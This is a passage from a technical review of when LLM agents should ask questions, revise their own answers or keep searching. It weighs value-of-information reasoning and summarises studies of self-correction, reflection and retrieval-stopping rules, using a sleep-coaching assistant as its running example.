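Under the value of information rule, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s, information is worth acquiring only when its expected value exceeds its cost. *Position* (2026) recommends this rule for agent systems in general, and *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) applies it to calling a critic. The decision there depends on how much the critic is expected to improve the current draft, so a critic that helps on average may still not be worth calling for a particular draft.

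For questions, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate the value in three steps:

1. Find the best reply the system could give now, and its expected usefulness given what the system believes.
2. For each possible answer to the question, update those beliefs, find the best reply again, and average the usefulness over the answers, weighted by how likely each one is.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second. Ask if the difference exceeds the cost of the question, and if several questions qualify, choose the one with the largest surplus.

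Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that, before subtracting any penalty for asking, the expected value of a question is never negative for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best of a fixed set of replies. The value is zero if the agent would give the same reply whatever the answer. For example, if a coaching agent would recommend the same bedtime whether the user's share of deep sleep was 12% or 14%, it has no reason to ask which it was. Methods that reward questions for reducing uncertainty, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, can still reward such questions.

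Permission is a special case because an assistant has to ask for it even when it is almost certain the user would agree, for example to share their sleep records with a doctor. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates the record of what the user has authorised from the system's guesses about what the user wants.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose advice that fits the user is worth 10 points and advice that doesn't is worth 2. Asking the data agent a question subtracts 0.2 points for tokens and waiting time, and asking the user subtracts 1 point for their attention. None of these figures comes from a study.

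The system first needs to determine whether the user's bedtime is irregular, which would make a fixed bedtime the right advice. It estimates a 60% chance of this. If it answers now, it recommends a fixed bedtime and can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points. The data agent can answer the question from the band's records, which raises the expected score to 10, or 9.8 after subtracting 0.2 for the query. The user can answer too, but people misjudge their own habits, so suppose the user's account is right 80% of the time. Following it gives an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points, or 7.4 after subtracting 1 for asking the user.

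The best plan then depends on whether the user would give up late evenings or wants to keep some of them. No sensor records that preference, and the system treats both possibilities as equally likely. Answering now has an expected value of 6 points. Asking the data agent adds no information about the preference, so the expected value falls to 5.8 after a 0.2-point penalty for asking. Asking the user raises it to 10, or 9 after a 1-point penalty.

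| Choice | Is bedtime irregular? | Would the user give up late evenings? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Ask the data agent | **9.8** | 5.8 |
| Ask the user | 7.4 | **9.0** |

Asking the user about bedtime scores 7.4, and answering straight away scores 6.8, so a developer who compared only those two options would conclude that the question was worthwhile. The question is unnecessary only because asking the data agent gives a better answer with less effort. A test for over-asking therefore has to account for what the system could have found out elsewhere.

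When the system is 87.5% confident in one plan, answering now and asking the preference question are both worth 9 points. Above that level of confidence, the system should answer without asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider letting the system answer first and the user object. Suppose the system picks one plan, states its assumptions, and is wrong half the time. If having to read and correct a wrong plan reduces the value to the user by 1.5 points, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 9.25, slightly better than asking first. But if 40% of users with the wrong plan accept it without comment, the value drops to about 8.

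The Personal Health Agent's reflection prompt includes the preference for the data agent, but it has no step for judging whether asking the user a question is worth their time.

### Which quantities are hard to estimate

The cost of computation is the easiest figure to obtain. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) separates whether a model needs a tool from how much the tool helps and whether it is affordable. It reports search costs of $0.94 and $5.80 for whole tasks in which GPT-5.5 decided when to search.

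The burden on the user is much harder to quantify. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question and acknowledge that this is a rough stand-in for mental effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply no penalty to messages within a word limit and a growing penalty as messages exceed it. Neither penalty reflects how tired the user is or that a fifth question may be more annoying than the first.

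The rule can also do worse than never asking if the model's probability estimates are wrong. When Dong and colleagues checked GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models' stated probabilities were fairly accurate in an animal-guessing game but less accurate for medical diagnosis. In a guessing test with a large penalty for asking questions, Gemini scored −0.96 using the rule, while never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule should not on average do worse than never asking, so Gemini probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

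A system can also undervalue a question because its list of possibilities leaves out the right one. In one test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model propose five guesses about what the user means, weigh them, simulate an answer for each, and score the resulting replies. If none of the five guesses is that the user works night shifts, the calculation assigns no value to asking about working hours. The method also evaluates only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

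The value of a reply can be measured when the task has a clear objective. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds its test around optimisation problems, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. Advice about sleep has no such objective, so a system has to rely on ratings from people or from another model. Training Zhang's gates similarly requires questions with known answers.

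A single run of a reflection loop does not show how much the loop helped, because it does not show what would have happened without it. *ToolGate* (2026), which trains a filter for tool calls, makes this point about those calls.

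## Experiments where the model reflects without new information

When a model reviews its own answer without new information, its accuracy can change for reasons other than the rereading. The second call can give the model a better prompt, more computation or another chance to write its answer in a readable format, and several studies have traced apparent gains to these.

### The 2023 result and the complaint behind it

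Huang and colleagues had the model answer, review its answer, and answer again with the review in view, using one call for each step. They chose benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported gains, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). The software in those papers compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop when they matched. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains under that rule. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA.

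A loop that stops once the answer is correct can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, so its harm rate is zero by design. It also needs the correct answers in advance, which makes the model unnecessary. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep their answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after a second. None of the four models scored higher after two rounds than at the start on any benchmark, although some of the losses were tiny, such as GPT-4-Turbo's drop from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K, a difference of three questions out of 200.

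In the same paper, Huang and colleagues also object that developers of earlier loops often compared them with a single model call, even though a loop uses several. They tested a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 against self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and self-consistency scored 88.2%.

The other complaint is that a weak first prompt leaves easy improvements for the second to make. Huang and colleagues reran the *Self-Refine* prompts from Madaan and colleagues on a writing task that requires the model to include a list of given concepts, and the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the full requirements into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8. Revising those drafts, with seven calls in total, lowered the score to 75.1.

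### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues repeated the basic test in June 2026 with newer models and a wider range of tasks. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model whose version changed partway through the experiments.

The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask for true-or-false values for a set of variables that make every clause in a list true. One sample problem has 19 variables and 40 clauses. Finding values that work can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the clauses. Accuracy rose after revision from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. For every model, revision changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of the problems.

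Results were weaker on other benchmarks. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, DeepSeek gained about four points and Gemini Flash Lite about six, while Mistral and Claude Haiku lost about a point or less. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, all five models improved, but only DeepSeek's and Gemini Flash Lite's gains were statistically significant.

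Claude Haiku did worse after revision in a version of the word game Codenames. The model must give one clue that points a partner to three target words out of six, and the partner gains a point for each right guess and loses one for each wrong guess. The review prompt allowed the model to keep its first clue, but Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues attribute the loss to needless replacement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and DeepSeek 77%, and both scored higher afterwards. Haiku's new clues were presumably no better than its old ones, and a reviewer can't check whether a clue is good the way it can check whether a clause is satisfied.

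To test whether checkability matters, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 subtasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard by how easily someone could verify an answer. The ratings correlated with the average gain from revision at ρ = 0.65, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The gain also correlated with the amount of reasoning a subtask requires, at 0.54. But checkability is a poor guide to the gain on a single task. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic-grid puzzles, which were rated harder to check than average. For the Gemini Pro model, the correlation between checkability and gain was only 0.13.

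A better first prompt might have delivered some of the same gain as the revision, a problem that Huang and colleagues also found in 2023. For the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt describes the model as a short-answer engine and asks for an exact string or number, while the revision prompt allows it to think step by step. The first SAT prompt asks for an assignment that satisfies every clause, but only the review prompt tells the model to check each clause in turn. Stav and colleagues made sure that the second prompt revealed no new facts about the problem, but permission to reason at length can still help.

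They also compared revision only with a single first answer, and they acknowledge not testing self-consistency or other sampling methods. Revision took two calls on SAT and three on the reasoning tasks. Their results therefore show that revision can help on checkable problems, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

### How often revision repairs and spoils answers

Zhang reported the fullest set of measured revision outcomes in September 2026, covering 29 models with downloadable weights. The study tested them on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim), for a total of 82 combinations of model and task. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

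The table gives recovery and harm rates for some of Zhang's combinations and for several from Stav and colleagues, who published the shares of repaired and spoiled answers needed to calculate the rates.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
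| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam (Stav and colleagues) | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause (Zhang) | 66.6% | 40% | 3% | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 79.5% | 48% | 4% | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 85.8% | 21% | 1% | +1.7 |
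| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected a larger share of its mistakes than OLMo did but still lost accuracy, as the accuracy-change formula predicts from its harm rate and high starting score. Claude Haiku gained 2.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but this looks much more like guessing again than like correcting mistakes. It started with 22 right answers out of 200, abandoned 17 of them and found 22 new ones.

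#### Wording and needless revision

A review prompt can push a model towards changing its answer. Huang and colleagues tested three wordings on Llama-2, which initially scored 62.0% on GSM8K. After one round of review, it scored 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, 46.5% when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct and what was wrong with it, and 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. The third wording lowered accuracy the least on GSM8K but the most on CommonSenseQA, where the score fell from 64.0% to 24.0%.

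Zhang ran a more controlled version on BoolQ, giving 11 models the same first answers and five different instructions. One was a neutral request to double-check, two encouraged the model to keep its answer (mildly or strongly), and two encouraged it to switch (mildly or strongly). Average accuracy fell under all five. It fell least with the neutral request, so both prompts to keep the answer lowered accuracy more than simply asking the model to double-check. Stronger encouragement to switch broke more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

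#### Gates that helped and gates that blocked gains

Zhang also trained gates, small classifiers that decide whether to allow a revision using only features of the first response, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer is in the right format. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%, even though the revisions it allowed spoiled 106 answers as well as correcting 276.

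On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gated system stayed at 56.1%. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reached 77.8% when every answer was revised and 71.3% with the gate.

For each combination of model and task, Zhang then had a selector choose whether to keep every first answer, revise every answer or use the gate. The selected policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. These figures are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every gate that the test questions were separate from those used to tune it. If they overlapped, the successful gates would look better than they are.

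### When the second pass only repairs the format

Some of Zhang's starting scores are surprisingly low. Llama-3.1-70B got 35.5% on GSM8K, whereas the much older Llama-2-70B got 62.0% on a sample of the same benchmark in the 2023 experiments. Zhang allowed OLMo-3-7B only 256 tokens per response on GSM8K, and similar limits or instructions to answer briefly may have lowered other models' initial scores. A second pass could then raise the score by giving the model another chance to finish its answer.

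Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect. Test software usually extracts the final answer from a longer piece of text and marks the response wrong if it can't find one. If a model runs out of tokens before stating its answer, and then states the same answer in its revision, its score improves although it has corrected nothing. They therefore split the change in accuracy into three parts:

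Change in accuracy = content change + format recovery − format loss

Content change is the net gain in right answers among responses that the software could read in both the draft and the revision. Format recovery covers right answers that it could read only in the revision, and format loss covers right answers that it could read only in the draft.

The study tested 29 combinations of model and task, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. In the 12 combinations where the software failed to read 5% or more of the first answers, format effects were larger than content changes. The same models appeared to get worse after reviewing their work when the prompts tended to cut off the revision, and appeared to improve when the prompts were repaired, although the content changed by about the same amount in both cases.

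An unreadable first response might still have led to a different answer from the one in the revision, so Chen, Qu and Wang added a more direct test. They kept the model's existing reasoning and forced the model to state an answer in a fixed format. Across 14 combinations, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. A gap remained in the two combinations with the largest effects, so format does not explain everything.

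The pattern also appeared in a small test of two very large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Content change was exactly zero in all five combinations, while total accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points. But among the small models, the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Qwen often changed their answers, frequently for the worse.

A recovery rate can therefore include answers that the model never got wrong. With almost no extra work, developers could publish the share of unreadable responses before and after revision, which would let readers judge how much of a gain is real.

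### Finding a mistake and fixing it

When the content does need correcting, the model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested locating separately from repairing. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each, mostly with human annotators, who agreed almost perfectly. Five models had to identify the same step or report that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct.

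Tyen and colleagues next gave a model the true location of the mistake and had it continue from there. It repaired many wrong solutions and did little damage to right ones. They concluded that poor self-correction came mainly from failing to find mistakes. They also found that more intensive checking, first by asking about every step and then by asking for reasoning about every step, made the models more likely to report a mistake in a solution that had none. Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm, which is one reason a thorough reviewer can have a high harm rate.

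Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and had each one judge and revise its own wrong solutions.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
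| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku rarely recognised a mistake but repaired about as many as GPT-3.5, so recognising errors did not predict repairing them. Li suggests that Haiku sometimes fixed a solution by redoing the problem, without identifying the fault. The hints, which were the models' own guesses at the faulty step, reduced the repair rate for GPT-3.5 and Haiku but not for DeepSeek, although Li writes that they hurt every model. Tyen and colleagues had supplied the true location of the mistake, so a correct hint may help where a model's own guess misleads it.

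Li also argues that stronger models make deeper mistakes, which are harder to repair. DeepSeek had the lowest repair rate, but that rate is based on five repairs out of 30, and its confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the rates of both weaker models. Li also had the models classify their own errors, so those classifications depend on the ability under test.

The larger problem is that Li asked for revisions only of solutions already known to be wrong. A model that called every solution wrong would therefore score 100% for recognition, and the design can't measure how often revision spoils right answers. Spoiling 45 of GPT-3.5's 332 right answers (13.6%) would cancel out its 45 repairs. For DeepSeek, spoiling five of 470 (1.1%) would cancel out the repairs.

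### Reviews that change nothing

Some reviews make an answer neither better nor worse. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026, not the Huang of the 2023 study) tested Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B on 60 problems each, ranging from competition mathematics to household planning and software repair. Every three steps, the model had to fill in a checklist about its progress, consistency, assumptions, direction and next decision.

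In an audit of 100 of Qwen's checklists, 90 were boilerplate stating that there were no contradictions and that the work was on track. Only eight found a real problem or led to a change of course. The checklist changed Qwen's answer in one of 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and never changed Llama's. With so few runs, the true rate at which Qwen changes its answer could be as high as 8.9%. The reviews also did harm by taking up space. Llama fell into repetitive loops in 23% of its runs and ran out of room in 25%. Neither model solved any of the ten competition problems with the checklist, although Qwen had solved one and Llama two by answering directly.

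The model received the checklist on a fixed schedule and filled it in within the same output as its work. A separate call with a clean instruction might have worked better. The pilot is good evidence that a model can write out a reflection step without changing anything, so a developer who sees neat checklists in a log should count how many led to changes.

#### Models that already review their own reasoning

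Reasoning models write a long working text before they answer, and they often return to a result with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 such texts from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find each possible answer in a text, and treated everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

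More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a good method for deciding when to reflect would do the opposite.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, looked at the checks that two reasoning models made after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Together, the models left 62 wrong answers uncorrected. In those cases, Chen and colleagues cut the text after the wrong answer and prompted for a fuller review covering the cause of the failure, what might have happened otherwise and a change of strategy, with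 examples. This corrected 43 of the 62.

That is a high recovery rate, but the researchers chose only cases where the answers were wrong, so the experiment does not show how many right answers the same prompt would have changed to wrong ones. It also had no comparison group in which the models simply tried again from the same point, which might have corrected some of the 43. Chen and colleagues found more effective checking in the newer MiniMax-M2, so the lack of real checking in these reviews may be specific to particular models.

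Comparing accuracy with the number of reflections can mislead, because harder questions lead to both more reflections and more wrong answers. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing how often a model reflected on the same questions. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity at the start of reflective steps and at the start of ordinary ones, then added it to or subtracted it from that activity whenever the model began a new step.

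Suppressing reflection cut QwQ-32B's tokens on GSM8K by 32.4% and its accuracy by 0.14 points. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used 43.2% fewer tokens and lost 0.08 points. The trade-off was worse on harder mathematics, where an 8-billion-parameter model used 31.6% fewer tokens but lost 3.84 points. Encouraging this model to reflect more raised its accuracy on the harder set by 0.92 points but used 50.4% more tokens. Much of the reflection was redundant, but the smaller models needed some of it for difficult problems.

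A reasoning model already checks its work, so a separate review step is a second check whose effect is hard to predict. In Zhang's tests, revising every answer raised Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on Corr2Cause from 74.0% to 78.3% but lowered it on BoolQ from 84.1% to 74.5%.

### Tying each diagnosis to an action

If a review often ends with the same verdict whatever is wrong, one remedy is to make different diagnoses lead to different actions. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested this in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* by adding the parts of a review step in stages. The task was to predict whether deaths in an armed conflict over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of their recent two-week level. The 310 cases came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and 65 of them escalated.

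They scored the forecasts with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of escalation warnings that prove right, and recall is the share of actual escalations that the system warns about. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A system that rarely warns may have high precision but poor recall, while one that always warns has perfect recall but poor precision. The results below come from Llama-3.3-70B, with a majority vote over three runs.

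| What the system did after its first forecast | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.278 | 0.385 |
| Reflected freely | 0.297 | 0.508 |
| Answered five diagnostic questions, then reflected | 0.296 | 0.508 |
| Answered the questions and chose a type of uncertainty, with the same action for every type | 0.304 | 0.508 |
| Answered the questions, then took the action for a randomly chosen type | 0.338 | 0.585 |
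| Answered the questions, chose a type and took the action for that type | 0.379 | 0.677 |

The diagnostic questions did not improve on free reflection, and naming the type of uncertainty barely helped. F1 rose from 0.296 to 0.379 only when the diagnosis determined the next instruction, such as to compare sources, give more weight to recent evidence or consider alternative forecasts.

The evidence that choosing the type helps is weak. Random types already gave about half of the gain, and the difference between random and chosen types has a p-value of 0.714, so a gap of that size would not be unusual if the two worked equally well. The p-value for random types against generic reflection is 0.497. The overall gain over the first forecast is 0.101, with a bootstrap interval from 0.020 to 0.185, but a second test of the same comparison gives a p-value of 0.202. With GPT-4o, random types did slightly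 better than chosen ones, at 0.345 against 0.328. In 12 countries outside the original test, generic reflection scored 0.290, the full system 0.280 and the first forecast 0.260.

Always predicting escalation would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 65 in 310, for an F1 of about 0.35, and five of the six versions score below that. The published figures imply that the version with diagnostic questions and generic reflection issued about 158 warnings and caught 33 escalations, about as many as 158 randomly chosen cases would contain. The full system issued about 167 warnings and caught 44, which is better than chance, though most of its warnings were false alarms.

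The model chose "model ambiguity" as its diagnosis in 76.5% of cases, so most cases received the same instruction, to explore alternative forecasts. The gain may come mostly from that instruction being better than the generic one, with matching actions to diagnoses contributing little.

None of the actions fetched new evidence. When the diagnosis was "insufficient evidence", the prescribed action was to request sources, but the system could not obtain any, so the instruction amounted to reasoning more carefully about the data it already had. All six versions received the same conflict statistics, economic indicators and model scores. Nemkova and Indukuri name the lack of new evidence as the main limitation and suggest connecting the diagnoses to searches and databases.

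### What these results leave open for loops that question other agents

In its review step, the sleep assistant can question an agent that has the records, a tool missing from Nemkova and Indukuri's work. The recovery rates in these experiments don't apply here, because they measure how often a model repairs an answer using only the information it already has.

The harm rates don't carry over to questioning other agents either, and they could be higher or lower there. A retrieved bedtime gives the model a specific reason to change its draft, which might reduce the arbitrary switching seen on BoolQ and in Codenames. But a data agent can return a wrong figure, a source of error that rereading doesn't have, and the main agent may replace a sound reply because of it.

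Zhang's results for gates are also a poor guide to the sleep assistant, because its reviewer has an easier prediction to make. Comparing a question about bedtime with a list of available records seems closer to checking a SAT solution than to judging a Codenames clue. The results from Stav and colleagues therefore give some reason for optimism, although their experiments did not include this kind of comparison.

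These benchmarks also don't measure needless questions. Each one scores an answer or a move in a game, and there is no user for the agent to ask about a bedtime or who could object to an unstated assumption. A loop that spared the user three questions but left accuracy unchanged would show no gain on these tests.

The experiments suggest a further control for the sleep assistant's loop, beyond rereading alone and a single pass with the same data access. The coach's first instructions in that single pass should also include the rule against asking for recorded data. Huang and colleagues got better results by moving the requirements into the first prompt than by making six further calls, and the same simple change might prevent many of the questions that the review step is meant to catch.

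## Experiments where the loop can fetch missing information

Question answering with repeated search is the closest controlled test of a loop that can fetch a missing fact. The model checks whether it has enough evidence, identifies what is missing, sends a query, reads the results and checks again. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where the director of *Home Alone* was born. A first search may show that Chris Columbus directed the film but not where he was born. A system that answers at this point has to guess, and one that sends another vague query may get nearly the same pages back.

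Unlike conversations with real users, these benchmarks have a known answer for every question and let researchers change only the stopping rule while keeping the documents and search engine fixed.

A search engine ranks existing documents by how well they match the query, nearly always returns something, and leaves the model to find the answer among irrelevant text. A data agent, by contrast, can interpret the question, calculate a result that no document contains, or reply that the records don't cover it. Distracting text is therefore a bigger problem in these experiments than it would be for the sleep assistant, while mistakes by a supporting agent hardly come up.

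### Searching too much and too little

Over-searching means continuing to search after the system has enough to answer, and under-searching means answering before it has enough. Researchers measure "enough" in different ways, so their rates of over-searching are not comparable. *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) counts the evidence as enough once the model can produce the correct answer. A model that remembers the answer from training would pass this test without finding any evidence. Other researchers require a document to support each step of the reasoning, or ask the model whether it could answer.

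To find the right number of searches, Sun and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-14B to make a fixed number of searches for every question. On Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough to answer a question, accuracy was close to its best with one search. On Bamboogle, whose questions link several facts, accuracy rose up to three searches and then fell. Beyond those points, the share of questions that the model could have answered before its last search rose markedly.

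The best number of searches also depended on the model. On Bamboogle, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen peaked at two searches and the 14-billion one at three, while a 3-billion version was still improving at the largest number tested. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so one answer moves the score by 0.8 points and the exact peaks are uncertain.

Accuracy does not always fall after a peak, either. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) reports a similar check on 200 HotpotQA questions, using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering with the help of retrieved documents. Accuracy with zero to four searches was 18.5%, 34.0%, 43.0%, 46.0% and 47.0%. Each extra search raised overall accuracy, but by less than the one before.

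### Queries that repeat earlier ones

Later searches add so little partly because they mostly return documents the agent has already retrieved. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,482 recorded runs of a research agent whose search tool returned ten documents at a time. Consecutive queries in the same run had an average similarity in meaning of 0.657, compared with 0.237 for unrelated queries. On average, 7.6 of the ten documents from the second search were new, but from the eighth search onward only 3.9 were.

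Documents the agent had already opened were especially likely to reappear. Of these, 54.9% turned up again in a later search, and 44.3% of the reappearances were in first place. Rewording a query is evidently not enough to get new information.

Chen and colleagues' remedy was a search component that receives the agent's current query along with the main question, the agent's reasoning and its earlier queries. Compared with a version that received only the current query, it raised the success rate of the agent whose runs supplied the training data from 72.0% to 78.7% on one research benchmark and from 45.3% to 49.2% on a harder one. Hiding earlier results would be riskier. When the researchers moved repeated documents to a separate list, 26.7% of the useful visits were to documents that an earlier search had returned and the agent had passed over.

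Agents also repeat searches outside the laboratory. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service. Repetition was most common in fact-finding sessions, which made up 88.6% of the labelled sample, and it increased as a session went on. Ning and colleagues suggest using near-duplicate queries as a signal to stop. The logs contain no final answers, so it is unclear whether the repeated queries hurt accuracy or only used up time. Developers can also address repetition in training. *PrimeSeeker* (2026) offers a set of example runs with fewer duplicate searches and page visits than comparable collections.

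These figures support the Personal Health Agent's rule against repeat questions. The rule relies on the reviewing model to detect repeats, but ordinary code could compare each new question with the earlier ones.

### Naming the missing fact

S2G-RAG uses a separate small model as a judge to control the loop. The judge reads only the question and the evidence collected so far, and answers yes or no to whether the evidence is sufficient. If the answer is no, it also describes the gap in four fields: a category, the entity concerned, the attribute wanted and a short explanation. For the *Home Alone* question, the entity would be Chris Columbus and the attribute his country of birth. Ordinary code adds those words to the original question to make the next query. The published prompts for research agents have similar fields, but the S2G-RAG researchers tested what the fields contribute.

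With Llama-3-8B writing the answers and a limit of four searches, the full system got 43.3% of HotpotQA questions exactly right. Removing the judge cut this to 27.5%. With an untrained judge given the same instructions and output format, the system reached 39.2%, so most of the benefit came from having a judge rather than from training it. Describing the missing information in free text instead of fixed fields gave a score of 41.5%.

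Without the judge, the system loses both the sufficiency verdict, which determines when to stop searching, and the gap description, which guides what to search for next. The ablation therefore can't show how much of the 15.8-point drop comes from losing each one. A fairer test would keep the gap description and run four searches every time. The loop was also slower, at 1.61 seconds per question against 0.38 for a single search.

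The judge erred towards caution, accepting insufficient evidence in 6.4% of cases and rejecting sufficient evidence in 31.6%. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because Li and colleagues counted evidence as sufficient once the search had returned the right articles, while the judge saw only sentences that another model had extracted from them. If the extractor dropped the crucial sentence, the judge was right to ask for more.

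*Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents SIM-RAG, a system that is closer to reviewing a draft. In each round, the main model writes an answer with its reasons, and a small critic accepts or rejects it. The critic doesn't identify what information is missing, so the main model has to work out the next query itself. To train the critic, the researchers ran the system on questions with known answers and labelled each attempt "accept" or "reject" depending on whether the answer was correct.

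With GPT-4 as the main model, SIM-RAG scored 39.8% on HotpotQA, compared with 35.7% for a single search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also requires linking facts from several articles, it scored 46.1%, compared with 28.7% for a single search. When GPT-4 replaced the small critic, the system did about as well on simple trivia but much worse on questions that required linking facts. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 accepted too many wrong drafts.

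They also tried a perfect critic, which had the correct answers and accepted a draft only when it matched them. On 500 HotpotQA questions, this reached 47.2%, while the trained critic reached about 30%. The gap shows how much the gate's mistakes lowered the score. No deployed system could close it entirely, because it wouldn't have the correct answers, an unfair advantage that the perfect critic shares with the 2023 loops Huang and colleagues criticised.

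There is less evidence on gap analysis in agents that write long reports. *VeriTrace* (2026) runs an ablation that removes the loops regulating an agent's reasoning, separately and together, on the same 100 research queries. The search tools, stored evidence and writing steps stay unchanged, so a difference in report quality can't come from better access to sources. But a long report has no single correct answer, so the measured effect depends on how the graders score it.

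### Estimating what another search is worth

Checking whether an agent has enough information to answer is not enough to decide whether it should keep searching, because two more searches may turn a plausible answer into a much better one. In *Stop-RAG*, Park, Cho and Lee (2025) therefore train a model to estimate the value of both stopping and searching again.

They treat the loop as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. The state s after search t contains the question and everything retrieved so far. The system has two actions, stop and continue, and receives a reward only at the end. The reward r is the quality of the answer it would write from that state, averaged over eight attempts. With a maximum of T searches, the basic training targets are:

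Value of stopping at s(t) = r(s(t))

Value of continuing from s(t) = the highest of r(s(t+1)), …, r(s(T))

Later in training, the targets also use the model's own estimates for nearby states, which makes them less noisy. At run time, the system stops when the estimated value of stopping exceeds that of continuing by a margin tuned on separate questions.

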